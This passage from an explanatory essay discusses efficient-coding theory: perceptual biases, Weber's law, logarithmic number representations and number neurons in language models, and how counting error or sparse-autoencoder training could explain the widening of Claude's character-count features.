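For example, suppose the typical error for a line tilted slightly from vertical is 2°, so that 1/J is 4, and that orientations become 5% less common with each degree of tilt. The pull towards vertical is 4 × 0.05, or 0.2°. If J is proportional to p², then 1/J grows by 10% per degree and the push away from vertical is 0.4°. The line therefore appears 0.2° more tilted than it is.

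This applies when the noise arises inside the brain. If the picture itself is noisy, the uncertainty is about the same at every orientation, so there is no push and the estimate moves towards vertical. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (Jeon, Choi and Kwon, 2025) cites several studies that found both patterns. The reversal is good evidence for uneven precision, but it does not show that the precision follows the frequencies exactly.

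Tong and colleagues asked 86 people to judge what percentage of dots had a certain colour, and found that people's precision did not match the frequencies they expected. A model that forced the two to match fitted worse than one that let them differ. The team then made two ranges of percentages especially common in another experiment. People's expectations followed the new frequencies, but their precision remained highest near 0% and 100%. Precision might still adapt over years, but a defender of efficient coding would then have to specify which past frequencies it adapts to.

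For number, the logarithmic tuning curves and Weber's law both fit the theory if the frequency of a number s falls roughly as 1/s. But Weber's law can have other causes. Pardo-Vazquez and colleagues (2019) trace it to how the brain accumulates noisy signals over time. A counting error proportional to the number would also produce it, even if all numbers were equally common.

### What an artificial network has to save

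An artificial network has no spikes to save, but its activations have a limited range and a limited number of dimensions. Suppose every activation has the same small amount of noise, and the limited resource is the total length L of the curve that the average activations trace. Precision at s then depends on how fast the average activation moves along the curve, v(s). The argument for the density of neurons applies to this speed, and gives

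v(s) = L p(s).

Common values would get longer stretches of the curve. With frequencies proportional to 1/s, equal ratios would get equal lengths.

Brain-like number tuning in an image network is not enough to show efficient coding, because such tuning can appear without training. Nasr and colleagues (2019) found number-tuned units in a network trained to recognize objects, and their tuning resembled that of number neurons in monkeys. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021) then found number-tuned units in a network with random weights, and traced their tuning to combinations of units whose activity rises or falls with number. Because that network was untrained, its tuning could not have adapted to how often different numbers occur.

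Training can make a network represent common values more precisely than rare ones, but perhaps only for a while. Jeon and colleagues report that Benjamin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to reproduce images, and that its precision for orientation and colour came to reflect how common each value was. This pattern faded as training continued and the network learned to reproduce everything well. This may be because common values produce most of the early improvement, while a network with enough capacity can later represent rare ones equally well.

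Jeon and colleagues trained a different kind of network on striped patches that were mostly near vertical or horizontal. The network compressed each image into five numbers and was most precise at these common orientations. It also reproduced both kinds of human error, although the bias away from common orientations appeared only after the researchers added noise to the compressed code. A tight limit on what the network can store may therefore keep the code efficient.

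### Numbers in language models

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether language models represent quantities logarithmically. The main experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five simple sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. Cacioli did the same for durations from a second to a year and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

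On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 500 and 1,000, while on a linear scale they are much closer together. The logarithmic scale matched the distances between the models' representations better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of model, kind of quantity and layer. For numbers in Llama, it explained up to 88% of the variation in these distances at the best layers, compared with at most 32% for the linear scale. The logarithmic scale also fit better in Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later.

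Nouns matched for frequency did not show this pattern, so it is not simply a side effect of common and rare words having different activations. The number of digits also explained much less of the variation than the logarithm. But the comparison does not rule out every other scale that compresses large values. For durations in Llama, a power of the value fitted better than the logarithm in nine of the 16 layers.

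Cacioli also counted about six million whole numbers in web documents and found that their frequency falls roughly as s^(−0.77). The paper treats this as close enough to 1/s to predict a logarithmic scale. But the simple theory adds up these frequencies, which gives a scale that grows as s^0.23. The step from 500 to 1,000 is then about 4.2 times as long as the step from 1 to 2. Cacioli's fits give an exponent of about 0.01, which makes the two steps nearly equal.

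The models therefore compress large numbers more than their frequencies alone would predict. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since the straight-line distance between two points on a curve understates the length of the curve between them. How numbers are used may also matter. Replacing 1 with 2 usually changes the meaning of a sentence more than replacing 501 with 502, so a model could learn a compressed scale even from text in which all numbers were equally common. Nobody has yet tested the role of frequency by training a model on text with altered number frequencies, and Cacioli describes the evidence as correlational.

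The models' behaviour is less consistent than their geometry. In the main task, they had to choose the larger of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75% of the time when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5%, and 89% when it was three times as large. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, which is within the human range, but the uncertainty range is 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's accuracy also depended on the ratio. Mistral's depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio. When Mistral compared two plain numerals, it was right only half the time.

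Llama and Mistral were also at chance for durations and lengths, but this may have been because the test mixed units such as minutes and hours, and the models failed to convert them. Cacioli planned to repeat the test with a single unit if the models represented different units separately. The models did, but Cacioli did not run the follow-up.

Cacioli tested whether the models use the scale by pushing activations along the direction that best predicts the logarithm of a number. In layer 5 of Llama, where the geometry is relatively weak, the push changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random push. In layer 23, where the geometry is strongest, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one. The contrast was smaller in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 and 2.3.

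Later layers may still use the scale, despite the weak effect there. A push in one straight direction can take an activation off a curved path, and with only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, many different directions fit the data perfectly. A better test would be to replace the average activation for one number with that for another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts.

Cacioli's direct test of precision is hard to interpret. The paper defines precision as the inverse of the distance between neighbouring values' activations, so precision is highest where the activations are closest together. If noise is equal everywhere, these are the values a readout would confuse most easily. The test's mixed results are therefore weak evidence for or against efficient coding.

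### Bell-shaped or monotonic number neurons

Average activations do not show the shape of a single neuron's tuning curve. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured neurons in 17 language models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded each neuron's activity at the number. Every model had neurons strongly tuned to number.

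These neurons had bell-shaped or monotonic tuning curves (monotonic curves only rise or only fall) depending on how the researchers chose them. When they ranked neurons by correlation with n, the top neurons were all monotonic. This was almost inevitable, because a symmetrical curve that peaks in the middle of the range has zero correlation with n, as its rise and fall cancel.

They then ranked neurons by how well a parabola fitted each neuron's curve on numbers left out of the fit. Bell-shaped neurons now appeared in every model. They made up 13% to 43% of the top 30 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but most of the Qwen models had none in the top 30.

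The second criterion, which Wu and colleagues call shape-agnostic, also favours some shapes. A parabola fitted over the range from 1 to 40 explains about 76% of the variation of a bell curve in the middle of the range if the curve's standard deviation is 6, but only 39% if it is 3. Narrowly tuned neurons could therefore rank far below broadly tuned ones even if their tuning were perfectly reliable. To find a family of narrow features, a researcher would need a criterion that doesn't assume any width, such as the agreement between tuning curves from two halves of the data.

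A neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve might respond to particular digits rather than to quantity. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared each neuron's curve for numerals such as "17" with its curve for words such as "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was 0.59 to 0.70. Randomly chosen neurons had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so much of the agreement is not specific to number neurons. Perhaps larger numbers tend to be longer in both formats, which could affect many neurons. Most Qwen models had lower correlations, down to 0.01. Some neurons in some models thus seem to respond to quantity in both formats, but the correlations for randomly chosen neurons weaken the evidence.

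Wu and colleagues also argue that the best code for number should be monotonic. They assume a single coordinate φ(n) between 0 and 1, with the same noise everywhere, and maximize the average of ln φ′(n) over the numbers that occur. The solution is Laughlin's cumulative distribution, which always rises with n and becomes a logarithm when frequencies are proportional to 1/n. A coordinate that rose and fell would give two different numbers the same value.

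This argument is compatible with bell-shaped units. In Ganguli and Simoncelli's model, the function D(s) is the same cumulative distribution multiplied by N, and it rises steadily. The units are bell-shaped because each responds only around one point on it. Wu and colleagues likewise present their derivation as a claim about the whole population's coordinate, not about single neurons.

### Why the character-count curves widen

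The character count has an advantage over number as a test of efficient coding, because researchers can calculate how often each count occurs. A line passes through every lower count before it reaches its full length, so the frequency of a count is roughly proportional to the share of lines at least that long. If half as many lines reach 80 characters as reach 40, a bank that carries the most information should have curves twice as wide at 80 as at 40.

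The predicted widths depend on the line lengths in the training text. If every line were about 80 characters long, all counts up to 80 would be about equally common, and the curves over that range should have equal widths. They would widen steadily only if lines of many different lengths were common. Anthropic has not published the distribution of line lengths in Claude's training text, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the widths Gurnee and colleagues found.

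Counting error is a rival explanation. Suppose each feature covers an equal range of the model's own count, but that count becomes less accurate as the line gets longer. A researcher who plots activity against the true count averages over texts in which the model has counted slightly too high or too low. This smears the curve. If the original curve has a standard deviation of w and the model's error has a standard deviation of e, the measured curve has a standard deviation of about

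√(w² + e²).

With w = 5, an error of 2 characters at low counts gives a width of 5.4, and an error of 6 at high counts gives 7.8. If each token adds an independent error, e grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If the model uses the wrong average token length, e grows in proportion to the count, as in Weber's law. The curves could then widen even if every count were equally common.

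Three experiments could help to separate these explanations.

| Experiment | If rare long lines cause the widening | If counting error causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Train small models on the same prose with more long lines | The curves for high counts become narrower | Little change, unless practice improves counting |
| Reach the same count with fewer, longer tokens | Little change | The curves for high counts become narrower |
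| Measure widths in single lines before averaging | The curves remain wide | The curves become narrower |

The first experiment tests efficient coding most directly, but a model that sees more long lines may also learn to count them more accurately, so narrower curves would fit both explanations. The second avoids this problem because it changes the counting task without changing the model, but it works only if the error grows with the number of tokens. The third works because an error that stays constant along a line shifts the whole curve without widening it. The second and third could be run on existing models, including the open ones that T-Tech studied.

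An accurate count matters mainly when a line is nearly full, so if precision followed importance, it would be highest near common line widths, even though low counts occur more often. Claude's tuning curves instead widen steadily as the count rises, which is evidence against a code based purely on importance, at least for the character count itself. Claude's separate features for the remaining space may provide the precision needed near the end of a line.

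### How the SAE can change the spacing

These explanations all concern the network, but an SAE can produce uneven spacing on its own. Errors on counts that are rare in its training text add little to its total loss, so the SAE could place more features at common counts even if the network treated all counts alike.

The size of this effect depends on the penalty. When an SAE that penalizes total activity tiles a circle, the extra loss at a point between two dictionary vectors grows with the square of the spacing between features. Minimizing the average of this extra loss over the training text makes the density of features along each part of the circle proportional to the cube root of how often that part occurs. A stretch that is eight times as common therefore has features twice as close together.

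Some SAEs instead fix the number of active features, so they don't penalize activity and only minimize reconstruction error. If the curve twists out of the plane spanned by neighbouring dictionary vectors, the squared error can grow with the fourth power of the spacing. The density of features is then proportional to the fifth root of the frequency, so a stretch of the curve must be 32 times as common to have twice the density. Two SAEs trained on the same activations could therefore space their features differently.

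The network's contribution and the SAE's can also combine. Let v(s) again be the speed at which the average activation moves along the curve, and let q(s) be the frequency of s in the SAE's training text. With a penalty on total activity, the number of features per character is roughly proportional to

v(s)^(2/3) q(s)^(1/3).

If the network's code is efficient and the SAE sees the same frequencies, v is proportional to q and feature density is proportional to frequency. If v is constant, the density is still proportional to the cube root of frequency. Features are further apart at high counts in both cases, because high counts are rare, so we can't conclude from wider spacing alone that the network has adapted to the frequencies.

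Claude's count features are stable across dictionary sizes, but Gurnee and colleagues did not vary the training text or the penalty, so either could still contribute to the widening. The response curves of their probes also widen. The probes don't use a dictionary, but they are also trained on examples. If each of the 28 line widths contributes the same amount of text, a count of 40 occurs about 14 times as often as a count of 140. This imbalance could have affected the probes unless the researchers gave all counts equal weight.

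The speed v(s) is a safer measure because it is computed from the average activation at each count, which does not depend on how common the count is as long as there are enough examples for a reliable average. To measure the SAE's contribution, a researcher could train two SAEs on the same model, one on text with short lines and one on text with long lines. Since the model would be the same, any difference in the spacing of the count features would come from the SAEs and their training text.
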